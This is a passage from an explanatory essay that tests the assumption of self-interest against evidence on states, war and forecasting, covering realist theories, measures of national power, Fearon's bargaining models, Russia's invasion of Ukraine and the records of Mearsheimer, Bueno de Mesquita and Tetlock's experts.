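People can easily say they would give blood for free without doing it, so the students' guesses may have been closer to real behaviour than these figures suggest. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim later ran field experiments at real blood drives in Ohio and found that gift cards attracted more donors, and that cards of higher value attracted more than smaller ones. Money therefore does matter, but a forecaster's own guess about how much it matters is likely to be too high.

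Miller argued in a later article that this belief also distorts what people say about themselves. If they think self-interest is the normal reason for doing anything, they may give selfish explanations for generous acts to seem sensible. A manager who says in a survey that a cleaner factory is simply good for business may believe it, or may care about pollution and be giving the reason colleagues expect.

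## Historical and statistical evidence on states

Edgeworth thought that self-interest governed war as well as contract. Scholars known as *realists* have taken this idea furthest, explaining international politics as a contest between states for security and power. Most realists treat each state as a unitary actor with one set of aims, and give little weight to the principles its leaders profess.

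### Enough power or as much as possible

Kenneth Waltz started from *anarchy*, which in this field means only that no ruler stands above states. He wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon quotes and criticises this line in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Waltz turned this idea into a full theory in 1979. No higher authority protects a state under attack, so it has to protect itself by arming or finding allies. States that neglect this lose out to those that don't, and the rest copy whatever worked. Waltz borrowed the reasoning from the economics of competitive markets. Like Alchian's companies, his states don't need to be clever, because the theory assumes only that they want to survive. But Waltz observed that states disappear far less often than firms, so the theory has to rely mainly on imitation rather than on the elimination of states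 that fail to adapt.

In Waltz's theory, power is a means to security, and a state can have too much power. A weak state invites attack, but a very strong one frightens others into arming or joining forces against it. Realists call this reaction *balancing*, and Waltz expected it to happen repeatedly. He did not claim to predict what a particular government would do in a particular crisis, much as Machlup did not expect price theory to predict what the X Corporation would charge.

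In a 2001 book, John Mearsheimer drew a harsher conclusion from five premises:

- No authority stands above states.
- Every great power has some ability to attack others.
- No state can be certain what other states intend.
- The main goal of a great power is to survive.
- Great powers think rationally about how to do so.

Under these premises, even a state that does not enjoy conquest has a reason to seek power. Its government cannot know whether a neighbour will be hostile in twenty years, so it is safest if that neighbour is too weak to hurt it. According to Mearsheimer, extra power keeps making a state safer until it dominates its region, so great powers try to maximise their power relative to everyone else's. He thought oceans made it practically impossible to dominate the world.

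The two theories imply different conduct in several situations:

| Situation | Waltz | Mearsheimer |
|---|---|---|
| A secure state could cheaply seize more territory | It often holds back, so as not to unite others against it | It takes the territory if the gain in power outweighs the cost |
| One state grows much stronger than its neighbours | The neighbours arm or ally against it | Each neighbour first tries to leave the job to another |
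| A state already dominates its own region | It has little reason to seek more | It tries to stop anyone from dominating another region |

Much of the disagreement is about whether states benefit from expansion. Mearsheimer cited a count in which the states that started wars won 39 of 63 between 1815 and 1980. This is limited evidence that they benefited, because a state can win a war and be less secure afterwards. Prussia beat France in 1871 and took Alsace-Lorraine, which helped make France a lasting enemy of the new German state.

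Germany then stopped expanding in Europe for four decades. A follower of Waltz can say that Germany already had as much power as was good for it. Mearsheimer argued that, for most of that time, Germany was not yet strong enough to win more. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how strong Germany was.

### Whether power is one number

The index scholars use most is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. To compare two states, researchers usually calculate the *capability ratio*, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both scores.

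Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting who wins when states threaten or use force against each other.

Part of the problem is that the index counts a country's resources but not the demands on them. China's economy was several times the size of Britain's when Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, but China used most of its output to feed its people. *The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) therefore argues that analysts should measure a country's net resources by subtracting its liabilities from its assets. Nobody has full accounts of this kind for the past two centuries, so Beckley multiplied gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per head as a rough substitute.

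Suppose one country has 100 million people who each produce £1,000 a year, and another has 20 million who each produce £4,000. The larger country has a GDP of £100 billion and the smaller one £80 billion, but on Beckley's measure the smaller country is 3.2 times as powerful. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a third measure, *surplus domestic product*, which is GDP minus what it takes to keep the population alive. If survival costs £600 per person, the larger country has £40 billion to spare and the smaller one £68 billion, which makes the smaller one 1.7 times as powerful.

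Beckley found that GDP multiplied by GDP per capita predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers better than gross measures did. But multiplying the two figures is a convenient rule that no theory of war requires, and it can give odd results. At market exchange rates, it would have made Switzerland about three times as powerful as Russia in 2023, while adjusting for Russia's lower cost of living puts Russia well ahead.

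Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to find the combination of the standard index's underlying data that best predicted how disputes ended. The resulting score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio, so the old index had failed partly because of how it combined its data. When they replaced the ratio with the new score in 18 earlier studies that had used the ratio to control for power, the fit usually improved. However, the score describes a pair of states and cannot rank every state on one scale, so it does not supply a quantity for each state to maximise.

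Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, argues that no single quantity of national power exists. Artillery does not help much in a trade negotiation, and a state cannot easily convert one kind of strength into another, so any total depends on arbitrary weights. The statistics used to calculate the total can also mislead. Nigeria's measured GDP rose by 89% when it revised its economic statistics in 2014, but no serious scholar would conclude that it had become almost twice as powerful. Similarly, military spending rises when a ministry overpays for its ships, even though the ships are no more capable.

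Kitchen also warns against avoiding these problems by judging power from results. The United States failed in Vietnam, yet few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam. A theory that counted every winner as the more powerful side also couldn't predict who would win.

Broad indices may still be good enough for long-run comparisons. *Deficiency of Disparity* defends using them to explain competition between great powers, but finds that they do less well at explaining particular wars, where doctrine, readiness and the ability to send forces to the battlefield can decide the result.

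### The price of a vote

The United Nations Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and military action, has five permanent members and ten others that serve two-year terms. If American governments use aid to pursue their interests, we would expect them to give more of it to countries that have just gained a vote on the council.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses records from 1946 to 2001 to compare the aid that each developing country received while on the council with what it received in other years. On average, a seat raised American aid by 59%. For a country that received the average amount, about $26 million a year in 1996 prices, that would be an extra $16 million. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

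The timing does not fit two other explanations for the extra aid. A country might get more aid because it was becoming more prominent, which could also have won it the seat, or because the seat drew attention to its poverty. The table shows Kuziemko and Werker's estimates converted into percentage changes from a country's normal level of aid.

| Year | Change in American aid |
|---|---|
| Before its election | −4% |
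| Election | +52% |
| First on the council | +55% |
| Second on the council | +104% |
| First after leaving | +22% |
| Second after leaving | +16% |

The increases after leaving are small enough to be due to chance. A country that had become more prominent, or whose needs had become better known, should have kept more of the money.

Kuziemko and Werker also compared years by the council's importance, which they measured by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned it. Countries begin campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they cannot choose to serve during a crisis. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170% more in the busiest third, or about 110% more after adjusting for national income.

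The same pattern appeared in United Nations aid during important years, and most of it seemed to come from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. American officials can also withdraw aid as punishment, as they did after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

This is good evidence for the claim about responses, because aid rose and fell with the value of votes. It does not show that the aid changed any votes, or that self-interest explains the usual level of aid, since a government could give to the poor in ordinary years and buy votes in a crisis. On one standard measure, each temporary member has less than 0.2% of the total voting power and each permanent member has 19.6%. Temporary members' votes may therefore have been worth buying mainly because a large majority makes a war look more legitimate. If so, the United States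 was paying to appear principled, which suggests that principles have some effect on other governments.

### Balancing that did not happen

Realist predictions about balancing have done less well in tests. In 2007 William Wohlforth and colleagues published a study of eight international systems outside modern Europe, covering more than two thousand years. They found no general tendency towards balance. Sometimes one state conquered the others, as Qin did in China in 221 BC. Rome eventually dominated the Mediterranean, and China was by far the strongest state in East Asia for centuries without facing a lasting alliance against it.

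Balancing can fail even if every state cares only about itself. Suppose a strong state threatens three weaker ones, and each would lose 30 if it conquered them. Each state that joins an alliance cuts the chance of conquest by 20 percentage points but gives up 10 to do so. Joining is worth only 0.2 × 30 = 6 to the state that joins, so none of them joins, even though each state's joining would be worth 18 to the three together. All three would be better off if they all joined.

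The historical record therefore counts more against a prediction realists drew from self-interest than against self-interest itself. Mearsheimer expected states to leave balancing to one another in this way, but a theory that fits both balancing and its absence predicts almost nothing. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, drawing on a review of four books, concludes that the strong versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence. A weak version might, but only if it separates the pressures Waltz described from the results he expected.

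After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, other major states did not form an alliance against the United States, although it was far stronger than any of them. Stephen Walt had argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats, and that a threat depends on distance and apparent intentions as well as strength. This would explain why Canada does not arm against the United States. But a forecaster using Walt's theory has to judge what other governments think a state wants, and the assumption that states maximise power was supposed to make that unnecessary.

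### Late expansion and early retreat

By the mid-1880s the United States had the largest manufacturing output in the world, but its army was smaller than Bulgaria's. Fareed Zakaria asked in a 1998 book why such a rich country took so long to expand abroad. Presidents had tried to expand earlier. Secretary of State William Seward bought Alaska in 1867, but the Senate did not ratify a treaty to buy the Danish West Indies, and in 1870 it rejected one to annex Santo Domingo. The country expanded much more from the 1890s, when the presidency had grown stronger and the federal government had a larger professional staff.

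Zakaria concluded that leaders expand when they control enough resources to do so, and that a nation's wealth does not help them if the government cannot tax or direct it. On this account, the power assumption still predicts what presidents wanted throughout the period, but to predict what the country did, a forecaster would also have needed to know how the Senate would vote.

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power declined sharply relative to others, and found that these powers often chose *retrenchment*, or cutting back their commitments. A simple power maximiser would instead hold on to everything it could, and some theorists expect a declining state to attack its rival while it still can. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* lists the usual methods of retrenchment as passing burdens to allies, spending less on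 the armed forces and staying out of disputes. Britain did much of this in the early 1900s, when it accepted American dominance in the Caribbean, allied with Japan and brought warships home to face Germany.

MacDonald and Parent counted up to 15 of the 18 cases as retrenchment. Six of those 15 states later recovered their rank, and none of the other three did. This difference could be due to chance, because three cases are very few. If each of the three had also had a 40% chance of recovering, there would still have been about a 22% chance that none did.

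Retreating can also help a state keep or gain power in the long run, much as closing a loss-making factory can raise a company's profit. MacDonald and Parent found that the speed of a state's decline explained how far it cut back, and that democracy, bureaucrats and interest groups mattered less than other scholars had thought. This is evidence against the view that states are greedy and short-sighted, but it supports the idea that governments respond to changes in relative power.

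### States that could have built the bomb

Few weapons increase a state's relative power more than nuclear ones. About thirty countries have had plants that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the hardest part of making a bomb, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, worked on a bomb for years and gave up in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

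Security explains many of these decisions. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and a bomb would have alarmed their neighbours. South Africa disarmed as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, shortly before its white government gave up power. American officials pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop their programmes. States that felt threatened and had no reliable protector, such as Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, built the bomb.

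This pattern fits Waltz better than Mearsheimer. A state that wants only enough security can reasonably rely on a protector, but Mearsheimer's third premise implies that no state can be sure a protector will keep its word. He could reply that his theory concerns great powers, and that Japan and West Germany were too dependent on the United States after 1945 to count as great powers. Security does not explain everything, however. Some scholars give more weight to leaders' ideas about their nation or to governments' wish for foreign trade. Many Swedes opposed the bomb on principle, and their opposition led to the same decision as security did.

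### Opening up the state

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed within days to remove the missiles. In a 1971 book, Graham Allison explained these events with three models.

The *rational actor* model treats each government as one person. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and placing shorter-range ones in Cuba was a quick way to catch up. The US blockade was a firm response that left Khrushchev time to back down.

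This does not explain why the Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secrecy and then built the sites in the open. Allison's *organisational* model treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations following their routines. The crews had no orders to do otherwise, so they built the sites to the standard pattern they used at home. American analysts recognised the pattern, and no strategist would have chosen it.

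In the *governmental politics* model, a decision results from bargaining between officials who want different things. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba, while his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. Most of the president's advisers could eventually accept the blockade.

Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis partly as the result of bargaining among President Kennedy's advisers. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the president chooses his advisers and can overrule them. Kennedy's secret recordings of their meetings, released much later, partly support Krasner's objection. Kennedy was more willing than most of his advisers to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, and he secretly did so. The rational actor model therefore seems most useful for explaining a leader's main choices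 in a crisis and least useful for explaining how thousands of other people carry them out.

If one leader makes a nation's main choices, the leader's interests may predict those choices better than the nation's interests do. In 2003 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set out a theory in which leaders want above all to stay in office, and must satisfy a *winning coalition*, the group whose support keeps them there.

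Suppose a leader has £100 million to spend on keeping this support. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers and officials can give each of them £100,000. A president who depends on 5 million voters could give each of them only £20, and would do better to spend the money on roads or schools. A lost war harms everyone a little, but the officers and officials may still prefer the dictator who pays them. An elected leader can't buy loyalty this way, and so should avoid wars that might end in defeat.

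Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported in 2002 that, between 1816 and 1987, democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started, while dictatorships won 21 of 35. Alexander Downes showed in 2009 that this advantage depends heavily on how researchers classify states and whether they leave out wars that ended in a draw, such as the American war in Vietnam. The theory may be right about leaders' incentives, but these results depend too much on such choices to prove it.

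The theory also suggests a different reading of the aid to Security Council members. Vreeland and Dreher point out that a seat can be valuable to a government even if the money does little for the country. In 2010 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that countries elected to the council tended to have slower economic growth and less press freedom than similar countries that were not elected, especially among non-democracies. One would expect this if the aid helped leaders to pay their supporters. For a forecaster, assuming that Yemen wants aid may therefore be quite different from assuming that its president wants money to stay in power.

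### Why rational states fight at all

War is hard to explain if states are rational maximisers, because it destroys some of what they are fighting over. Fearon asks why the two sides do not agree beforehand on the settlement that the war would have produced and avoid the destruction.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Any division that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ as shares of the prize, both prefer any peaceful deal that gives A a share between

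*p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ.

The gap exists whenever war wastes lives or money, however strong or greedy either side is. Anarchy, the absence of a world government, does not by itself explain war, because states can still make a deal that suits them both. There might be no acceptable deal over a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but Fearon doubts that this is often the obstacle. States can add money, trade one issue for another, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate building contracts.

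The result depends on what the states are maximising. If each cared only about its strength relative to the other, and war would cost both the same amount, avoiding that cost would not improve either side's position, so they would have less reason to make a deal. Real states usually also worry about third parties, which gain relative strength when a war weakens two rivals.

Fearon thinks there are two convincing explanations for war between rational states. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to lie about them. Suppose A is making a final offer to B over the $100, with the same even odds. War would cost A $20. It would cost B $20 if B is irresolute but only $5 if B is resolute, and A cannot tell which B is. An irresolute B will accept $30, but a resolute B will accept no less than $45.

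If A offers $45, it avoids war and keeps $55. If it offers $30, it keeps $70 when B is irresolute, but fights a war worth $30 to it when B is resolute. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is irresolute, the lower offer is worth 0.8 × $70 + 0.2 × $30 = $62 on average. A therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 20% chance of war. A resolute B cannot prevent this by announcing its resolve, because an irresolute B would make the same announcement.

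Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, which Japan won. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not share this information, because the Russians would not have believed a simple boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan of attack.

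Fearon's other explanation is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the $100 is a province's income for one year, and two states are dividing two years' worth. The winner of a war keeps all the remaining income, and a war costs each side $20. B would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but A is growing, and by next year B's chance will be only 30%.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole $100 this year. Next year B could gain only 0.3 × $100 − $20 = $10 by fighting, so A will offer it no more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most $110, so B attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B $130 and A $70 over the two years, but A could not credibly promise to give B $30 next year. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive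 war of this kind.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem, since each side is tempted to break any agreement with a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, and points out that the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for some time.

Fearon's models assume that a state acts as one person. He adds in a note that leaders who gain from a war without bearing its costs are probably very important in practice. Suppose a war would bring a country $10 billion and cost it $20 billion, but its leader would receive 30% of the benefit and bear 5% of the cost. The leader would gain the equivalent of $3 billion and lose $1 billion, so would prefer the war.

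Two equally selfish states may therefore make peace in one case and fight in another, depending on what each believes and what it can promise. A forecaster who knows that both want power can predict that they will bargain hard, but not whether they will fight.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western politicians called President Vladimir Putin irrational. Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato disagreed in their 2023 book *How States Think*, which argued that most states are rational most of the time. According to *What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck, 2023), they consider a state's goals rational if it puts its survival first. They consider its strategy rational, whatever the result, if its leaders rely on "credible" theories of how the world works and reach their decision through open debate. They call a theory credible if its assumptions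 are realistic, its logic is consistent and the evidence supports it.

Mearsheimer and Rosato argued that ten decisions others had called irrational, including the American escalation in Vietnam, were all rational. They accepted that four other cases were irrational. They thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine was rational because Russian leaders saw Ukraine's growing ties with the West as a threat and, by Mearsheimer and Rosato's account, agreed on the response. They rated it as more rational than the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to the New York Journal of Books review of *How States Think*.

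Gluck argues that the evidence is too thin. The book's evidence for the theory behind the invasion is Putin's speech that day and a newspaper column predicting a quick Russian victory. It does not deal with Putin's often-stated hostility to Ukraine's identity as a separate nation, which might also have been a motive. It cites an old American intelligence memo and the Russian foreign minister's word as evidence of open debate, but there is a good deal of evidence that the debate was not open. Many senior officials did not know about the plan in the weeks before the invasion, and others apparently told Putin what he wanted to hear. If so, the decision fails the book's own test.

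Gluck similarly complains that, on Vietnam, Mearsheimer and Rosato show that President Johnson met his advisers but say little about whether he listened to them. He also thinks that relying on credible theories is hard to distinguish from weighing the likely results of each option, the standard account of rationality that they reject. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) objects that Mearsheimer and Rosato misread psychologists who revise particular assumptions about rational choice as denying that leaders are rational.

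The definition is also too broad to help much with prediction. Several competing theories of international politics count as credible under it, and they often recommend opposite policies. The American Conservative notes that Mearsheimer regards the eastward expansion of NATO, the Western military alliance, as rational, although he blames it for the war. A decision by NATO's members not to expand, if made for realist reasons, would also have counted as rational. A state can therefore meet the definition without maximising power or anything else.

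One could sharpen the power assumption to say that Russia expected the invasion to increase its relative power. That may well be true, but Finland and Sweden responded by joining NATO, as Waltz's account of balancing would suggest. Both of Fearon's explanations also fit. Russian leaders may have underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight, or feared that it would grow stronger and closer to the West and that no promise to stay neutral would last. The theory that leaders pursue their own survival fits too, if Putin thought a quick victory would strengthen his position at home.

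These explanations differ on what could have prevented the war. If Russia attacked because it misjudged Ukraine's strength, better information might have been enough. But that information would have done little to reassure a government that feared Ukraine's future growth, and might have made it more anxious to attack. Someone who knew only that Russia wanted power could not have told which explanation was right.

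## Forecasts made by assuming self-interest

After Russia invaded Ukraine, scholars could explain the invasion by the pursuit of power in several different ways. Forecasts published before the event are a harder test of the assumption, because nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit what happened. In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) wrote that predictions of events soon to unfold are the best tests of social science theories, and made some predictions of his own.

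### Europe after the Cold War

Mearsheimer's main forecast was conditional on Soviet forces leaving Eastern Europe, American and British forces then going home, and NATO ceasing to work as an alliance. Europe would then have about five dominant powers instead of two, and so ten pairs of great powers that might fight instead of one. Strong states would have more chances to bully weak ones, and governments would more easily misjudge which alliance they were facing. He expected the next few decades to be less violent than 1900–45 but substantially more prone to violence than 1945–90.

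By 1993 the Soviet Union had broken up, leaving 1,656 long-range nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, argued that the United States should help Ukraine to keep them. He also called it "inevitable" that Ukraine would keep them whatever other governments did, because it feared Russia, could not match the Russian army and had no protector.

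| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Without a Soviet threat, the United States will probably leave the Continent, and NATO may fall apart | American troops stayed in smaller numbers, and NATO grew from 16 members to 32 |
| 1990 | If the superpowers leave, Europe will see more wars and crises | They did not both leave, but there were wars in Yugoslavia from 1991 and Ukraine from 2014 |
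| 1990 | If they leave, Western European states will fear each other more and cooperate less | The European Community of 12 became a union of 27, most of which share a currency |
| 1990 | More European states will most likely get nuclear weapons | None did, and Ukraine and Belarus gave up those they had inherited |
| 1990 | Hungary and Romania may go to war | Both joined NATO and the European Union |
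| 1993 | Relations between Russia and Ukraine will probably get worse, with Crimea one of the disputes | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 |
| 1993 | Ukraine will keep its nuclear weapons | It agreed to give them up in 1994, and the last left in 1996 |
| 1993 | Nobody will give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee of its security | Nobody promised to defend it |
| 1993 | Ukraine's army would resist a Russian attack but eventually lose | It drove Russian forces back from Kyiv in 2022, with Western weapons, and fought on for years |

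Defenders of the 1990 article can say that most of its misses do not count, because the American troops never left. Critics can reply that the same theory led Mearsheimer to expect them to leave. He was careful to mention that a partial Soviet withdrawal was also quite likely, and *Primed for Peace*, a more optimistic article by Van Evera from the same period, described him as a "qualified pessimist". The general forecast of more violence was right. The wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine each killed far more people than the 15,000 or so deaths he counted in Europe's wars between 1945 and 1990. But the Yugoslav wars came from the collapse of a state, not rivalry among five great powers, so they lend his reasoning little support.

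The 1993 article has had more admirers. Marginal Revolution's *John Mearsheimer on Ukraine and nuclear weapons, in 1993* (2014) called it "prescient" the month Russia annexed Crimea. ThinkScotland's *Is Prof. Mearsheimer being proven right about nuclear deterrence?* (2023) went further and blamed the war on Ukraine's decision to disarm. No event can confirm that claim, because it depends on what would have happened if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons. Duck of Minerva noted in a reply to the 2014 post that scholars disagree about how far such weapons prevent wars.

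Mearsheimer correctly forecast conflict, but he did not rely only on the assumption that states pursue power. He gave four reasons to expect trouble: a long, open border between two great powers, the danger of extreme nationalism after a grim history, specific disputes such as Crimea, and large minorities on each side. Only the first follows directly from his theory. He also warned that extending NATO's protection to Ukraine would enrage Russia, and in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014) he attributed the crisis mainly to Western policies. Because he had given reasons to expect conflict with or without NATO's involvement, we cannot tell from the war which of them mattered.

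The forecast about Ukraine's nuclear weapons was the most confident, followed most directly from the theory and failed most clearly. Sinovets and Budjeryn, who used Ukrainian and American archives, found that American leaders assumed Ukraine wanted the weapons to deter Russia, while Ukraine's position had developed into a claim that it rightfully owned them. That claim let Ukraine treat the weapons as something it could sell. It could not launch the missiles without Moscow, and it gave them up in return for aid, fuel for its power stations and a set of promises. According to Respublica's *The nuclear message from Russia to the rest of the world*, the signatories of the 1994 agreement pledged to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

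Mearsheimer had assumed self-interest and predicted the opposite. The bargain could reasonably be called self-interested too, but a theory that fits both outcomes is empty in the way Sen described.

### From interests to a number

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who helped to develop the theory that leaders want above all to stay in office, has made far more forecasts than Mearsheimer, and in a form that others can score. His method starts by asking experts for three numbers about everyone with a say in a decision: the outcome they are arguing for, how much influence they could have, and how much they care about this issue compared with others. The simplest forecast is an average of the positions, weighted by influence times concern:

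sum of (influence × concern × position) ÷ sum of (influence × concern).

Suppose three parties are bargaining over a yearly subsidy for the ferry company.

| Party | Subsidy it wants | Influence | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | £10 million | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Transport ministry | £40 million | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Ferry company | £90 million | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |

The forecast is (40 × 10 + 30 × 40 + 30 × 90)/100, or £43 million. The company has the least influence, but it cares twice as much as the others. If the Treasury gave the subsidy its full attention, its weight would double to 80 and the forecast would fall to about £34 million.

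The full model, described in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011), also works out what each party would do to every other. Suppose the Treasury is deciding whether to challenge the transport ministry, and values winning at 1 and losing at 0. The ministry's concern is 0.5, so in the model it has a 50% chance of resisting. If the Treasury would win 70% of such fights, counting the help each side expects from others, a challenge is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The Treasury challenges the ministry if leaving it alone is worth less than 0.85.

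A newer version adds a fourth number for each party that measures how much it prefers reaching a deal to sticking to its position. The parties start unsure whether their opponents will use pressure or give way under it, and they revise their beliefs as they bargain. The model repeats the bargaining from the changed positions until another round would leave the parties worse off on average.

The parties in this model are self-interested only in a limited sense. The experts supply each party's position, and the model assumes that the party pursues it shrewdly while protecting its own security. The model treats a charity that wants a larger subsidy for the sake of the islanders the same way as the company, and a "true believer" who refuses any compromise gets a 0 on the fourth number. Accurate forecasts would therefore be evidence that people bargain strategically, but not that they all want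 profit or power.

### Ninety per cent of what?

The best-known claim about the model is that it is right about 90% of the time. The figure comes mainly from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst. In an article from the Hoover Institution, Feder says that the agency tested the model on "scores of issues" before the outcomes were known. In a 2011 article, Bueno de Mesquita puts the total at more than 1,700 cases, but admits that it is unclear what "accurate" meant because most of the assessments did not explain how they measured it.

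Kesten Green pointed out in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the model's numbers had also been right in about 90% of cases. Bueno de Mesquita replied in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that Feder had counted two kinds of success. Both the model and the analysts predicted the right direction in about 90% of cases, but the model was exactly right in about 60%, and the analysts half as often. Feder also reported that the model was right whenever it and the analysts disagreed.

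If those counts are fair, the model adds considerable precision. But Feder was hardly a detached judge. *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, in Science News, reports that he had used the model well over a thousand times. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the scoring, because the CIA has released some of the questions, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and when Brazil would hold its presidential election, but not when it asked them.

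The psychologist Philip Tetlock called the record impressive but raised two objections. A 90% success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were, since some forecasts, such as a dry day in Phoenix, are easy to get right. Beating individual experts is also not difficult, because a simple average of their opinions often beats them.

Researchers have since compared the model with simpler methods on 162 decisions by the European Union. Christopher Achen found that the weighted average did at least as well as any of the complicated models in the original comparison. The table gives average errors from Bueno de Mesquita's later analysis, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, with all governments treated as equally influential.

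| Method | Nine further decisions with complete data | All 162 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Older bargaining model | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| Newer bargaining model | 8.9 | 22.8 |
| Weighted average | 11.8 | 22.5 |

The older model, the source of the 90% figure, did much worse than the average. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the European Union is a poor test because its members cooperate repeatedly and trade votes, while his models are about contests in which the parties can threaten each other. The newer model beat the average, by 16.9 to 19.4, on the 37 decisions with no existing policy to fall back on. The newer model also lacked its fourth number for all 162 decisions. But nine decisions are very few, and he tested the newer model after the outcomes were known. A rival bargaining model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues had an average error of 19.5 on the 162.

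In a second test, also on known history, Bueno de Mesquita used 1980 data to predict the level of democracy in about 100 countries for each year up to 2008. For the first decade, assuming that nothing would change was twice as accurate, with an average error of 8% against the model's 16%. After the Cold War ended, the model did better, with an average error of 20% against 26% in the 1990s and 19% against 29% after that.

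These comparisons suggest that most of the accuracy comes from knowing what each party wants and how much it cares, which is the information that assuming everyone wants profit or power was supposed to replace. Working out each party's strategy seems to add a smaller and less certain gain.

### Experts with one big idea

Tetlock's own study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, tested people instead of models. Over about two decades he collected some 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts typically gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's military spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

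He scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. An expert is well *calibrated* if things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and *discriminates* well if they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who always quotes the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another.

The *Brier score* combines both. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Providence (2016) illustrates it with forecasts of whether Brazil will become a permanent member of the Security Council. If it does, a forecaster who said 95% scores better than one who said 90%. Confident errors raise the score sharply. Someone who gives ten events a 90% chance each will average 0.09 if nine of them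 happen but 0.33 if only six do, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

The experts barely beat a rule that gave each of the three answers the same chance, though, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Their accuracy depended little on experience and more on how they reasoned. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's labels, calling those who explained most things with one big idea *hedgehogs* and those who drew on many ideas *foxes*. The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

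Experts whose forecasts failed often said that they had almost been right, that the event was late, or that some condition had not held. Defenders of Mearsheimer's 1990 article usually make the last argument. It may be fair, but an expert who accepts it every time will never learn that a theory is wrong.

A person who explains everything by profit or power is a hedgehog, but Tetlock's result does not show how well that particular idea predicts. His hedgehogs had many different big ideas, some of which contradicted each other, and realists did about as well as people who put more faith in international institutions. Simplicity was not the problem either, since statistical rules that just extended past trends beat both foxes and hedgehogs. In a 2011 debate summarised in Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods*, the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, arguing that trying to account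 for everything produces a muddle. Bueno de Mesquita objected that Tetlock had chosen people for their knowledge of facts and not for their methods, so general theories had not yet been fairly tested.

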